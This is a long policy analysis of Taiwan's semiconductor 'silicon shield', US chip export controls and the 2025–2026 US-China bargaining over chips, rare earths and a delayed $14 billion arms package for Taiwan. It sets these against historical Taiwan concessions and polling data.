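Matthew Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, bases a strategy for deterring China on the equipment controls. His 2023 chapter, *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, compares chips to oil. He cares less about stopping China from buying chips than about stopping it from becoming the OPEC of chips, able to cut off other countries. He would extend the controls to machines for making older, 28-nanometre logic chips, and perhaps to the power supplies, vacuum systems and other components that Chinese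 toolmakers buy from American, Japanese and European companies. If China still needed foreign chips, Xi would have less reason to be confident that its economy could withstand a war.

A government that wanted only to strengthen the shield would therefore sell China plenty of chips and none of the machines for making them. But those sales would give away the lead in compute that the chip controls are meant to protect. The United States has to choose how much of that lead to give up to keep China dependent. Its decision to license some chips since 2025 moves towards dependence, whether or not that was the intention.

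Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, agree that China's dependence deters an attack, but think broad controls destroy that dependence. They argue that Taiwan is protected by the whole network behind TSMC: Dutch lithography machines, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals. They call this network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation of interlocked shields. When Washington uses the network as a weapon, China has a strong reason to replace every part of it, and once China has done so, it will lose less by going to war. Pham and Scholten would limit the controls to technology with direct military uses, and give them expiry dates and clear conditions for removal.

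They also borrow the political scientist Dale Copeland's argument that trade restrains leaders only if they expect it to continue. A government that expects to lose its access anyway gives up little by fighting. Existing restrictions also weaken the threat of further penalties. If a complete cut-off would do China 100 units of harm and existing restrictions already do 30, a cut-off after an invasion would add only 70. If Washington offered to lift restrictions in return for good behaviour, this would be less of a problem, because China would lose the chance of relief by attacking.

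The disagreement is partly about whether the controls caused China's drive for self-sufficiency. In 2014, eight years before the controls, China's government set out to build the world's leading chip industry, and it aimed to meet 70% of domestic demand by 2025. Chinese companies made only 5.9% of the chips used in China in 2020, according to a congressional commission that McCallion quotes. The controls probably made an existing ambition more urgent, especially for Chinese companies that would otherwise have kept buying better foreign chips.

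Both sides could be right about different years, because the controls on chipmaking machines may keep China dependent until about 2030 and leave it more independent afterwards. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China won't have a working extreme ultraviolet machine before 2030, and they say their advice assumes the risk of war is spread over the near and distant future. If most of the risk is in the next few years, Pottinger's strategy looks better, though it depends on Washington enforcing the controls more consistently than it has since 2025.

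### Factories that nobody could run

McCallion, of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours American military restraint, thinks both hopes and fears about the shield are exaggerated. In 2022 a Chinese economist said that China "must seize TSMC" if it faced sanctions like those on Russia. But fighting could damage the plants, engineers could leave or refuse to work, and the United States and its allies could stop supplying machines, parts and chemicals. Pottinger agrees that the factories would struggle to produce much, even after a quick Chinese victory. He adds that TSMC depends on customers trusting it with their designs, and few would do so if China controlled it.

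The factories are therefore a weak reason to invade. McCallion thinks the threat of losing their output is also a weak deterrent, because Beijing may accept enormous economic losses if it believes force is its last chance to gain Taiwan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026, adds that Beijing wanted the island long before modern AI existed. It also reports that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from using foreign foundries, including TSMC, for their advanced chips. Beijing would have little reason to impose such a ban if it planned to take over TSMC's factories.

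This evidence is persuasive about China seizing the factories, but not about China shutting them down. A shutdown could hurt the American AI industry as much as a seizure, and Chinese companies would suffer less from it if they had already stopped using TSMC.

That possibility is a serious problem for the "broken nest" proposal. In a 2021 article in the US Army War College's journal, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China invaded, preferably through an automatic system so that Beijing would believe the threat. The name comes from a Chinese saying that no egg stays whole under a broken nest. A less violent version may already exist. Pham and Scholten note that ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely.

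Threatening to demolish its chip factories would help Taiwan deter an invasion if Beijing thought it could run them, because Beijing would then be sure they would be worthless afterward. But if McCallion and Pottinger are right, China would gain little from the factories anyway, so demolishing them would add little to its losses. The damage would fall mainly on Taiwan and its other customers, including the American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. If China's aim were to slow American AI, demolishing the factories would help it do so.

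Taiwan might not carry out the threat either. The factories would be vital to its recovery if it fought off the invasion, so its leaders would want to delay destroying them. An automatic system would remove that choice, but it could go off by mistake. In 2023, after an American congressman raised the idea of blowing up TSMC, Taiwan's defence minister said the armed forces would not tolerate it. Switching the machines off remotely is less open to these objections, because engineers might later be able to turn them back on.

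### What American intelligence says about Beijing's plans

Much of the alarm in Washington centres on 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army. Fox News traces the date to a 2021 warning by Admiral Davidson, then the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, which gave rise to the term "Davidson window". The US intelligence agencies now say that Chinese leaders do not plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026), published in March, says that Beijing will probably keep trying to create the conditions for unification short of conflict. It adds that Chinese officials recognise that a landing would carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

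A few months earlier, the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). Both judgements can be correct, because an army can be ready for a war that its leaders have not decided to start. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) notes that the new assessment contradicts a common reading of remarks by a former CIA director. Some China experts told The Washington Times (2026) that the assessment was faulty. It describes China's plans as of early 2026, which Xi could change.

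The agencies say that Beijing, in deciding whether to use force, will weigh the readiness of its army, the actions and politics of Taiwan, and whether the United States would intervene. They don't present this list as complete, but it doesn't include chips. Their section on China and Taiwan mentions semiconductors only among the costs of a war to the United States and the world. For a president choosing between a Taiwan concession and the chip controls, this means that giving up the readiness to defend the island would change something American intelligence is almost certain Beijing considers, while keeping or loosening the controls may barely affect its decision.

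Forecasts of an attack are vaguer. Bloomberg Economics says a war and a total blockade each have a low probability over the next five years, but expects the risk of conflict to grow as China gets stronger. *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*, the Asia Business Daily's summary of the same research, gives the likelihood of a blockade as "very low" and that of a war as "low". A reader could take "low" to mean a 2% chance or a 15% chance, which would justify very different policies.

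### Making the chips in Arizona

TSMC's American factories do little to change what China would lose in a war, since most of their chips go to American companies and the controls apply to those chips too. But the factories reduce what China could gain by cutting off the United States. If Taiwan supplies about 90% of America's advanced chips now, losing that supply would leave the United States with about 10%. If factories in the United States met the Trump administration's target of 40% of demand, the country would still have at least 40%.

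New chip factories in the United States will make Taiwan a less useful target in the long run, but they give China a reason to attack before they are ready, which is the logic of preventive war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick call this a shrinking window of opportunity. In August 2025 they doubted that the United States would become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030, partly because chips made in Arizona still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by the end of his term. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks American production may come too late to make much difference to the AI race because Arizona is short of labour and water.

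As new factories let the United States make more of its own chips, it will probably have less reason to fight for Taiwan's and less to lose from a large concession on Taiwan. Bloomberg's figures on German carmakers show how quickly this kind of dependence can fall. Losing Taiwan's chips would put up to 1.9 million of the carmakers' vehicles at risk in 2026, but only about 1 million in 2030, as new factories open in the United States and Europe.

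The Stimson Center argues that cooperation on AI chips could strengthen Taiwan's silicon shield by giving Washington a deeper interest in the island's security. Pham and Scholten accept a TSMC plant in Arizona as a sensible hedge because the rest of the supply chain stays spread among allies, but they object to rebuilding the whole chain in the United States. Such a rebuilding is still a long way off, since Nvidia's Vera Rubin system alone relies on 150 partners in Taiwan.

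The Council's September article recommends that American officials use this dependence to make a business case for stability in the strait, both at home and to Beijing. The case is strong at home, because the companies that spend most on AI would suffer badly from a crisis and have influence in Washington. It is harder to make in Beijing, because explaining how much a blockade would hurt Nvidia and OpenAI would also show Chinese leaders how much damage they could do. They might pay more attention to Bloomberg's estimate that a year-long blockade would cost their own economy 8.9% of GDP.

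### Why nobody has isolated the effect of the controls

Research on trade and war in general gives some support to those who want to preserve dependence. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of countries from 1962 to 2014 and found that more trade made conflict significantly less likely and less intense. Friendly countries also tend to trade more. To separate the effect of trade from that of friendship, the study used changes in trade caused by improvements in air transport relative to shipping, which helped some pairs of countries more than others for reasons unrelated to their politics.

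Another study, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), compared international crises to see which combinations of conditions accompanied escalation. It concluded that spreading production across many countries generally promotes peace and that bringing it home can do the opposite. But *Microchips and sneakers* found that trade can stop keeping the peace when a weaker state becomes better at turning its gains from trade into power. Trade in advanced chips could have this effect, because selling China more of them might give it more to lose in a war but also a better chance of winning.

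None of these studies isolates the effect of the chip controls on the risk of a war over Taiwan. Feng and colleagues' data end eight years before the controls began, and a ban on a few very powerful products may not have the same effect as a general fall in trade. There is also no comparable case without the controls, and several other things changed in Taiwan at about the same time. Bloomberg Economics tracks Chinese military activity and official rhetoric in an index of tension, which peaked around August 2022, two months before the controls, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited the island. The index rose markedly again after Lai Ching-te, whom Beijing regards as a separatist, became Taiwan's president in 2024. This timing fits political causes better than the chip controls, but patrols and speeches may reveal little about whether China's leaders have become more willing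 to fight.

Even a small effect on the risk of war would matter. A war that cost the United States 6.6% of its GDP would cost about $2 trillion, so if chip controls raised the yearly risk of war by one percentage point, the expected cost would be around $20 billion a year, before counting any deaths. That is slightly more than China spent on H20s. If controls on chipmaking machines lowered the risk by one point, they would save the same amount in expectation.

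Four years without a war is too short a period to detect an effect of that size. If the controls doubled the yearly risk of an attack from 1% to 2%, the chance of four peaceful years would fall only from 96% to 92%. The peace since October 2022 is therefore almost as likely if the controls doubled the risk as if they had no effect on it.

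## Taiwan and chips in actual negotiations, 1971 to 2026

The United States has made concessions over Taiwan before, and its records of two of those bargains are now public. The records show what officials said in private, but outsiders can't yet check this for the talks of 2025 and 2026.

### Two earlier trades

On 9 July 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, secretly met Premier Zhou Enlai in Beijing. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that they had mentioned Taiwan only briefly in that first session, but the declassified transcript shows that they discussed it at length. He told Zhou that the United States was not advocating two Chinas or a separate Taiwan. He also offered to withdraw two thirds of the American forces on the island soon after the war in Indochina ended, and to reduce the rest as relations with China improved. Nixon went further in Beijing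 on 22 February 1972, when he told Zhou, "There is one China, and Taiwan is a part of China," although the communiqué at the end of his visit was more careful.

Nixon's handwritten notes for the trip describe Taiwan and Vietnam as a trade-off, but he got little help on Vietnam. Zhou did not promise to make Hanoi settle, though he advised it that summer to negotiate as well as fight. China increased its military aid to North Vietnam, which launched a major offensive about a month after Nixon's visit. Nixon gained more from the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders had been slow to agree to a summit, but they invited him within weeks of the news of Kissinger's trip. In May 1972 he signed the first agreements limiting the two countries' nuclear weapons in Moscow. China brought this about simply by receiving him. Washington could have delayed the troop withdrawal from Taiwan if the war had continued,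 but Nixon could not easily take back what he had told Zhou about Taiwan's status.

The 1982 communiqué began with a Chinese threat in October 1981 to downgrade relations unless the United States set a date for ending arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing had already downgraded relations with the Netherlands over submarines for Taiwan. Reagan wanted to keep China's cooperation against the Soviet Union. In January 1982 he refused Taiwan the advanced fighter aircraft it wanted, and in the August communiqué he agreed to reduce sales gradually, without an end date. On the day the communiqué was issued, he also signed a secret memorandum, declassified in 2019. It made the reductions "conditioned absolutely upon the continued commitment of China to the peaceful solution" of its differences with Taiwan, a condition Beijing had never accepted.

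For some years Washington reduced its arms sales to Taiwan by about $20 million a year, though it adjusted the figures for inflation and helped Taiwan build its own fighter jet. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush, who was campaigning for re-election, ended this concession after about ten years by selling the island 150 F-16s. His officials justified the sale by citing the fighters China was buying from Russia. China later massed missiles on its coast and fired some into the sea near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996.

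### Chips for rare earths

The talks of 2025 and 2026 involved chips as well as Taiwan. The table lists the main concessions.

| Date | What Washington gave | What Beijing gave | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | Sales of chip-design software and the H20 | Licences for rare earths | American cabinet members said there was one |
| October 2025 | Lower tariffs and a one-year suspension of its wider blacklist | A one-year suspension of its wider rare-earth controls, and soybean purchases | Both governments announced a single package |
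| December 2025 | Sales of the H200, with a 25% charge | Nothing announced | None |
| May 2026 | Further delay to the $14 billion arms package | Purchases of farm goods and aircraft | Trump said the package depended on China but named no price |
| September 2026 | Further delay, a provisional trade truce and an AI dialogue | The same truce and dialogue | Unnamed sources tied the delay to the summits |
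| November 2026 | Further delay, and the old wording on independence | Agreement to draw up an action plan | None |

In early April 2025 China responded to Trump's new tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within days Washington required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, which stopped those sales. The two governments agreed a tariff truce in Geneva in May, but magnet exports resumed more slowly than American officials expected. The Commerce Department then blocked sales of American chip-design software to China.

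In London in June, China agreed to issue rare-earth licences, and in early July Washington allowed the software sales again. In mid-July, Nvidia announced that it would get licences for the H20. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, also described the H20 as a negotiating chip the administration had used in Geneva and London.

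The two men's accounts are direct evidence that Washington traded access to chips for rare earths, though both had a reason to describe the decision that way. Nvidia had lobbied hard for it, and the administration's critics were more likely to accept a concession made in exchange for magnets than a favour to a company. The evidence is stronger for the design software, because Washington blocked sales during the dispute and allowed them again as part of the settlement.

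In August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. That money would come from an American company, so it was not a Chinese concession. Beijing then discouraged its companies from buying the chip, which suggests it valued the H20 less than Washington had assumed.

Washington may have made small concessions on Taiwan during the same talks. In July the Financial Times reported that the administration had refused to let Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, stop in New York. In September the Washington Post reported that Trump had declined to approve more than $400 million of military aid for the island while he sought a trade deal. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Trump also said that summer that Xi had promised not to attack Taiwan while Trump was president. Such a promise would be a larger concession than soybeans, but Beijing did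 not confirm it, and Trump did not say he had given anything in return.

The dispute over technology soon restarted. In late September Washington extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. On 9 October China widened its rare-earth controls to cover foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese material. When Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, they suspended both measures for a year. Washington also halved a 20% tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, and China promised to buy soybeans. According to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*, the tariff truce was to run until November 2026.

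The Busan meeting produced the clearest exchange in the sequence, and Taiwan was not part of it. Trump told reporters afterwards that Taiwan "never came up". The American concession on technology concerned which companies Washington blacklisted and left the limits on chip performance in place.

### Chips for China and arms for Taiwan

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. He wrote that Xi had "responded positively". A January 2026 rule allowed the Commerce Department to consider licences case by case.

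Because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, the government collects its share as a tariff on imports. *Trump Holds Taiwan's Arms, Taxes Its Chips* (Shalev, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the H200s come from Taiwan and enter the United States on their way to China. If Chinese companies spent as much on H200s as they had on H20s, almost $18 billion, the tariff would raise about $4.5 billion. Nvidia and its customers would share that cost. Neither government announced any Chinese policy change in return.

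Ten days after the H200 announcement, Taipei said that Washington had approved arms worth about $11 billion. The package included HIMARS rocket launchers, howitzers, anti-tank missiles and drones, according to Cebu Daily News' *$11 billion in arms sales to Taiwan approved by US*. It followed a $330 million sale of parts in November, two weeks after the Busan meeting. China held live-fire drills around the island before the end of the year.

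These two decisions are poor evidence that Washington was trading away Taiwan, since it armed the island soon after a successful summit. Nor do they suggest that looser chip controls would calm the strait, since access to the H200 did not stop the drills. Access might have made the drills shorter or milder, but nobody outside the Chinese leadership can tell.

### A package ready for signature

Taiwan's next arms package was larger, at about $14 billion, mostly for air-defence missiles. In February 2026 Xi told Trump to handle arms sales with "prudence", and Trump said he was "talking" to Xi about them. By mid-March officials had finished preparing the package and were waiting for Trump to approve it. Newsmax's *Sources* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, said Washington was keeping it quiet until after Trump's visit to Beijing, which was then planned for 31 March to 2 April. Another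 $6 billion of equipment was awaiting approval.

A Taiwanese source told Reuters that Beijing wanted to delay the arms sale and had reduced its military pressure on the island to improve the atmosphere before the summit. Of the 2026 reports, this comes closest to describing a trade of a delayed arms sale for less military pressure. But the source described Beijing's aims and did not claim that the two governments had agreed to such a trade. China could also have reduced its patrols for other reasons and resumed them after the visit.

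### The Beijing summit

When Trump's visit finally took place, Xi told him on 14 May that Taiwan was the most important issue between the two countries and that mishandling it could lead to "clashes and even conflicts", according to Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Trump in Beijing* (2026). An anonymous White House official told the Washington Post that Trump had not responded to the warning and had moved on to the next subject, as the Washington Examiner's *Xi warns Trump of ‘clashes’ and ‘conflicts’ over Taiwan* reports. On the flight home, however, Trump said that he and Xi had talked at length about Taiwan, including arms sales, and that he had listened to Xi's concerns but had not commented.

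The public results were mainly about trade. China agreed to buy American farm goods and Boeing aircraft and to reopen its market to American beef and poultry, and the two governments planned joint boards on trade and investment. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also says that they would build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Washington publicized the deals, while Beijing presented strategic stability as a doctrine. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compares the two governments' accounts and finds that they meant different things by the phrase.

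In a Fox News interview that aired just after the visit, Trump said of the $14 billion package, "I'm holding that in abeyance and it depends on China," and called it "a very good negotiating chip". Associated Press' *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026) notes that he had been pressing China to buy more American goods and help pressure Iran.

That statement is the best evidence that an American president was using arms for Taiwan as leverage. It doesn't show that China bought American goods in exchange for the delay. China's purchases came in the same week, but it had also bought soybeans after Busan, where, according to Trump, Taiwan had not come up. Beijing therefore had other reasons to buy, including lower tariffs. Trump also made the statement after the purchases, so he seems to have been hoping for something else.

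### From one summit to the next

Marco Rubio told the Senate in June that the $14 billion arms package was still under review and that "paused" was the wrong word, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan arms sale under review, not 'paused'* (2026). American officials were also checking whether they had enough weapons for operations in Iran, and one said Washington had become much more likely to split the package into smaller sales. UA.News' *Trump has yet to approve $14 billion Taiwan arms sale*, which summarises a Japan Times report, adds that the package was expected to include Patriot missiles, a radar and a command system. The Republican congressman Michael McCaul said in August that he expected Trump to send the package to Congress soon and did not think relations with Beijing would affect arms sales, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress*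 (2026).

Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, unnamed sources gave the South China Morning Post a different explanation. They said the administration was considering delaying the package further to keep relations with Beijing harmonious, perhaps until after the November and December summits. One source said Trump had thought of waiting until the end of his term, in late 2028 or January 2029, but that officials with a harder line on China had strongly resisted. The Taiwanese journalist 楊 (2026) relays these claims in *140 億美元對台軍售將被延至年底處理*. Waiting until January 2029 would delay the package by nearly three years from the time it was ready.

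China had also reportedly threatened to cancel Xi's September visit. If the threat was about arms for Taiwan, it would mean that Beijing was making the visit conditional on a US concession, which would fit what the Reuters and South China Morning Post sources said about the delay. The best-supported trade in 2026 is therefore a delayed arms sale in return for summits that went ahead smoothly. Trump valued those meetings, but their value depends entirely on what the governments agree there.

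### The Washington summit and the AI dialogue

On the eve of the 24 September talks, a senior American official told Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA) that Trump would soon decide on the arms package, according to CNA's *川習會在即 美官員：川普很快就新一批對台軍售做決定* (2026). The article also reports Rubio's statement that the review was not aimed at Taiwan and that much of it was about industrial capacity and America's own defence needs. ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) reports that the sale was still on hold five days after the talks.

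The summit produced the first agreement in this sequence specifically about AI. Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The next exchange was due by November. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune in September 2026. The incident channel could be valuable if one government mistook damage caused by an AI system for an attack by the other. But neither side had to limit what it built, and both made the same commitments, so the agreement did not need a concession on Taiwan to balance it.

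Xi asked for more on Taiwan during the visit, including in a public call for Washington to "oppose" independence, but no public source shows that he offered the AI dialogue in return or threatened to withhold it. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden did not announce a Taiwan concession for that agreement either.

In CNA's *美學者分析川習會* (2026), Ken Moriyasu of the Hudson Institute said Trump might use the September, November and December meetings to seek Chinese help in ending the wars in Iran and Ukraine, and would probably approve the arms sale to Taiwan if the two sides could not cooperate by the end of December. Moriyasu did not think the delay meant Washington was abandoning Taiwan, because Trump had approved the $11 billion package the previous year. The exchange he described, Chinese help with the two wars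 in return for withholding the weapons, did not involve AI.

### Shenzhen and the weeks after it

Washington issued its rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The leaders still agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Xi warned of major disruptions over Taiwan. Xinhua reported that he wanted to keep AI under human control, but did not name any result from the September dialogue. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

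Zack Cooper, an Asia specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, doubted that the two leaders had reached any agreement on Taiwan. According to Fakti.bg's *Expert*, he expected no announcement on the arms package for at least a month, and possibly none until after the G20 summit in December. He also expected Washington to tighten its chip controls further.

New trade disputes arose despite the friendly language in Shenzhen. About a week later, the administration proposed tariffs of up to 40% on Chinese goods, to take effect no earlier than 2027, according to Jauns.lv's *Vēsturiskais" samits nemaz neizrādījās tik "vēsturisks*. China announced export controls on some walking robots and their parts from 29 December, and Reuters reported that limits on certain AI products would follow. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami*, from a German investors' website, says that China's suspension of its rare-earth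 controls was due to end on 10 January 2027, and that Trump and Xi planned to meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December to discuss trade, AI rules and Taiwan.

On 4 December Trump attended a groundbreaking for TSMC's expansion in Arizona and then visited the Reagan Library in California. UDN's *140億美元對台軍售 川普：會做出決定* reports that when a reporter at the library asked about the $14 billion package, he said only that "we will make a decision". He had still not approved it, almost nine months after Reuters' sources had described it as ready and ten days before the G20 meeting.

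### Whether Taiwan and chips were part of one bargain

Washington used both arms sales to Taiwan and China's access to chips as leverage, but no public source shows it offering concessions on both in a single deal. It allowed exports of chip-design software in exchange for rare-earth licences, and US officials say it did the same with the H20 chip. It apparently delayed the arms package mainly for the sake of the summits, and perhaps also to get help with Iran.

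The timing suggests that the chip and arms decisions were not parts of one large concession. In December 2025 China gained access to better chips while Taiwan received approval for more arms. In November 2026 Washington restricted China's access to chips abroad while it kept Taiwan's arms on hold. Both times China gained on one issue and lost on the other, which could reflect an attempt to balance the two but could also be chance. If the decisions were unrelated and each was equally likely to go either way, this would happen on both occasions one time in four. Different officials also worked on the two issues, under different laws.

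China has offered or withheld rare earths, farm purchases and probably Xi's attendance at summits as leverage, and may have reduced its patrols for a while. There is no public record of China offering to limit its own AI development in return for either chips or a Taiwan concession. Xi's statements about keeping AI under human control come closest, but he called for both countries to work on it and proposed no limit that inspectors could check. China's coming controls on exports of some AI products would limit what it sells abroad but would not slow its own work on AI.

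That record doesn't show whether China would accept such an offer, because Washington does not appear to have made one and Beijing has no reason to state its terms before anyone asks. Supporters of trading Taiwan policy for AI restraint therefore can't cite these talks as a first attempt. The two governments have mostly traded things that are easier to count and withdraw, such as export licences and tariffs.

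### "Nothing has changed"

The administration says its Taiwan policy is the same. A senior official told Reuters so in March, Rubio repeated it in June, and Trump said in Beijing that "nothing has changed". Some evidence supports this. Trump declined to adopt the word "oppose", and he approved more arms for Taiwan in the first year of his second term than Biden had in four. Washington has also delayed arms sales for diplomatic reasons before, and analysts told Reuters that administrations had for decades timed approvals around meetings with Beijing.

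Critics think Trump has changed the policy in practice by discussing arms sales with Xi and saying that a sale depended on China. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* says that, depending on the details, those discussions could have set aside the Reagan-era assurance about consulting Beijing. When reporters raised it, Trump said the 1980s were "a long way" in the past. He also suggested that Taiwan's leaders were seeking independence because they wanted a war and expected American help. That suggestion could lead Beijing to think Washington would blame Taipei for a crisis, which would weaken deterrence even if no official text changed.

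William Yang, of the International Crisis Group, described the result as one of Taiwan's "nightmare scenarios", in which other countries negotiate over the island without including it. The criticism of Trump's words is convincing because he himself said publicly that the arms sale depended on China. That encourages Beijing to bargain over the next sale, whereas a quiet delay before a summit would leave it guessing about the reason. Reagan's secret condition in 1982 tied arms sales to China's behaviour towards Taiwan, whereas Trump appeared to tie them to things that would not make the island safer.

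The Foreign Policy Research Institute nevertheless warns against reading too much into Trump's remarks. It notes that his words often don't lead to action and that officials and members of Congress who favour continuity remain influential. It also thinks closely spaced summits leave too little time to prepare a major agreement. These are reasons to doubt a sudden grand bargain, but they do little to rule out a series of delays, since each summit in 2026 gave Washington a new reason to wait for the next.

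### Other explanations for the delay

Trump's words show that he saw the package as leverage, but not that leverage was his only reason for holding it. The package consists largely of air-defence missiles, which the United States may also have needed for operations in Iran. This makes Rubio's explanation more plausible than it would have been for the howitzers and rocket launchers in the December 2025 package. Trump may have been responding to a shortage as well as trying to please Beijing, and he might have given whichever reason suited his audience.

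The dates don't show which of those reasons caused the delay, because there were so many meetings between Trump and Xi. Of the 275 days from 14 March to 14 December 2026, 204 fell within the two months before one of these meetings, counting the one planned for Miami, so a delay for any reason would have come shortly before a summit about 74% of the time. An approval after the G20 would not settle the question either, because by then the Pentagon might have more missiles and Trump would no longer have a summit to protect.

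The effect on China is just as hard to establish. China did not attack Taiwan while Washington withheld the package, but American intelligence agencies had said in March that China had no plan to invade in 2027. No one can say how Beijing would have behaved if Trump had signed the sale in the spring. It might have cancelled a summit, held more drills or done very little.

Private promises also remain possible. The American accounts of the May summit did not mention Taiwan, although Trump said he and Xi had discussed it at length. In 1971 the public did not know what Kissinger had offered Zhou, and his memoirs played down the offer eight years later. Historians could correct him only after the transcript became public, about three decades after the meeting.

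## What Taiwan, the US Congress, allies and publics would accept

Other people would have to carry out or accept anything Trump and Xi may have promised each other in private. Taiwan's legislators decide how much the island spends on weapons, Congress writes American export law, and Japan and South Korea decide how far to rely on American protection. Any of them could make a concession on Taiwan less valuable to Beijing or more damaging to Washington.

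### What people in Taiwan tell pollsters

Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, surveyed 1,206 adults by telephone between 20 and 26 January 2026, with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nearly 60% would 'resist' Chinese invasion without U.S. help* (2026). That month the Taiwan Inspiration Association, a group in Taipei, published a poll about who would come to the island's aid. *Most Taiwanese doubtful of self-defense* (Huang and Pan, 2026) gives no sample size, so the poll deserves less weight. The Institute for National Defense and Security Research (INDSR) in Taipei polled 1,127 people from 28 to 31 May, two weeks after the Beijing summit, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

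| Question, in brief | Poll | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Would you resist a Chinese invasion "at all costs" if the US sent no forces? | Academia Sinica | Yes 58.7%, no 36.2% |
| Would you if the US did send forces? | Academia Sinica | Yes 56.5%, no 34.8% |
| Is the US a credible country? | Academia Sinica | Yes, about 34% |
| Would the US send troops? | Taiwan Inspiration Association | Yes 42.1%, no 56.4% |
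| Would Japan send troops? | Taiwan Inspiration Association | Yes 51.1%, no 47% |
| What is the best way to keep Taiwan secure? | INDSR | Self-reliant defence 44.9%, goodwill to China 29.7%, closer US defence ties 11.8% |

Taiwanese willingness to fight seems to depend little on American help. More people said they would "definitely" resist without American forces (41.2%) than with them (34.4%), perhaps because some assumed that American soldiers would do much of the fighting. This makes Brookings' worry that a concession would weaken Taiwan's will to resist less convincing. But respondents had to imagine only that American forces stayed away, not that Washington had traded away their defence two years earlier and never delivered the missiles.

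Answers like these can be a reasonable guide. In February 2022 about 58% of Ukrainians told the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology that they would resist a Russian invasion, and Ukraine did resist when Russia invaded later that month. Unlike Taiwan, however, Ukraine could bring in weapons by land. Answers in Taiwan also differ by party. Most of those willing to resist support the governing Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), while supporters of the two main opposition parties, the Kuomintang (KMT) and the Taiwan People's Party, tend to say they would not, according to Younger (2026), in *Majority willing to resist China in attack, survey finds*.

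The share of respondents in Academia Sinica's surveys who see the United States as credible has fallen from about 45% in 2021, by far more than sampling error could explain, while the share who see China as credible has risen to 17%. But only 1.9% favoured unification as soon as possible and 5.8% favoured declaring independence as soon as possible, while most preferred some version of the status quo. An American statement opposing independence would therefore oppose something few people want soon.

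The INDSR result made headlines because more respondents chose goodwill to China than defence ties with the United States. But they had to name one best approach, so the result may understate support for those ties. Someone who wants Taiwan to defend itself may well want American missiles to do it with, and in January 69.5% supported buying American weapons. *Public sees no easing in pressure from China* (Su, 2026) reports that nearly 80% of respondents in the INDSR poll saw no drop in Chinese military pressure after the May summit. If China offered to ease that pressure in return for a concession on Taiwan, people on the island would have to notice the change before they gave anyone credit for it.

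### What Americans and specialists say

Nearly two thirds of Americans told the Reagan Institute's 2026 summer survey that Taiwan's security matters to US security and prosperity, and the view was shared across party lines, according to Focus Taiwan's *Two-thirds of Americans say Taiwan's security matters to U.S* (2026). When the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked in 2022 how the United States should respond if China invaded, 65% supported sending Taiwan more arms and 62% supported using the navy to prevent a blockade, but only 40% supported sending troops. If opinion is still similar, a president might anger more voters by halting arms sales than by ruling out sending troops, although ruling out troops would be a much larger concession.

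In January 2024 CSIS published a survey of 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts. Most thought China could impose a quarantine or blockade, and only a minority thought it could carry out an invasion. The answers are almost three years old and are mostly about what China can do, so they don't establish what it intends to do.

### Taipei's reply to the "negotiating chip"

President Lai's government has avoided a quarrel with Trump, whose approval it needs for a held arms package. The day after Trump called the package a negotiating chip, Lai's spokeswoman said that American policy had not changed, thanked Trump and pointed out that US law provides for arms sales, according to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP. She also called Taiwan sovereign and independent, conceding nothing to Beijing. Lai still says that only the island's people can decide their future. In November his deputy foreign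 minister, Chen Ming-chi, said that the timing was "very much up to" Trump but that the need was urgent (NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump*).

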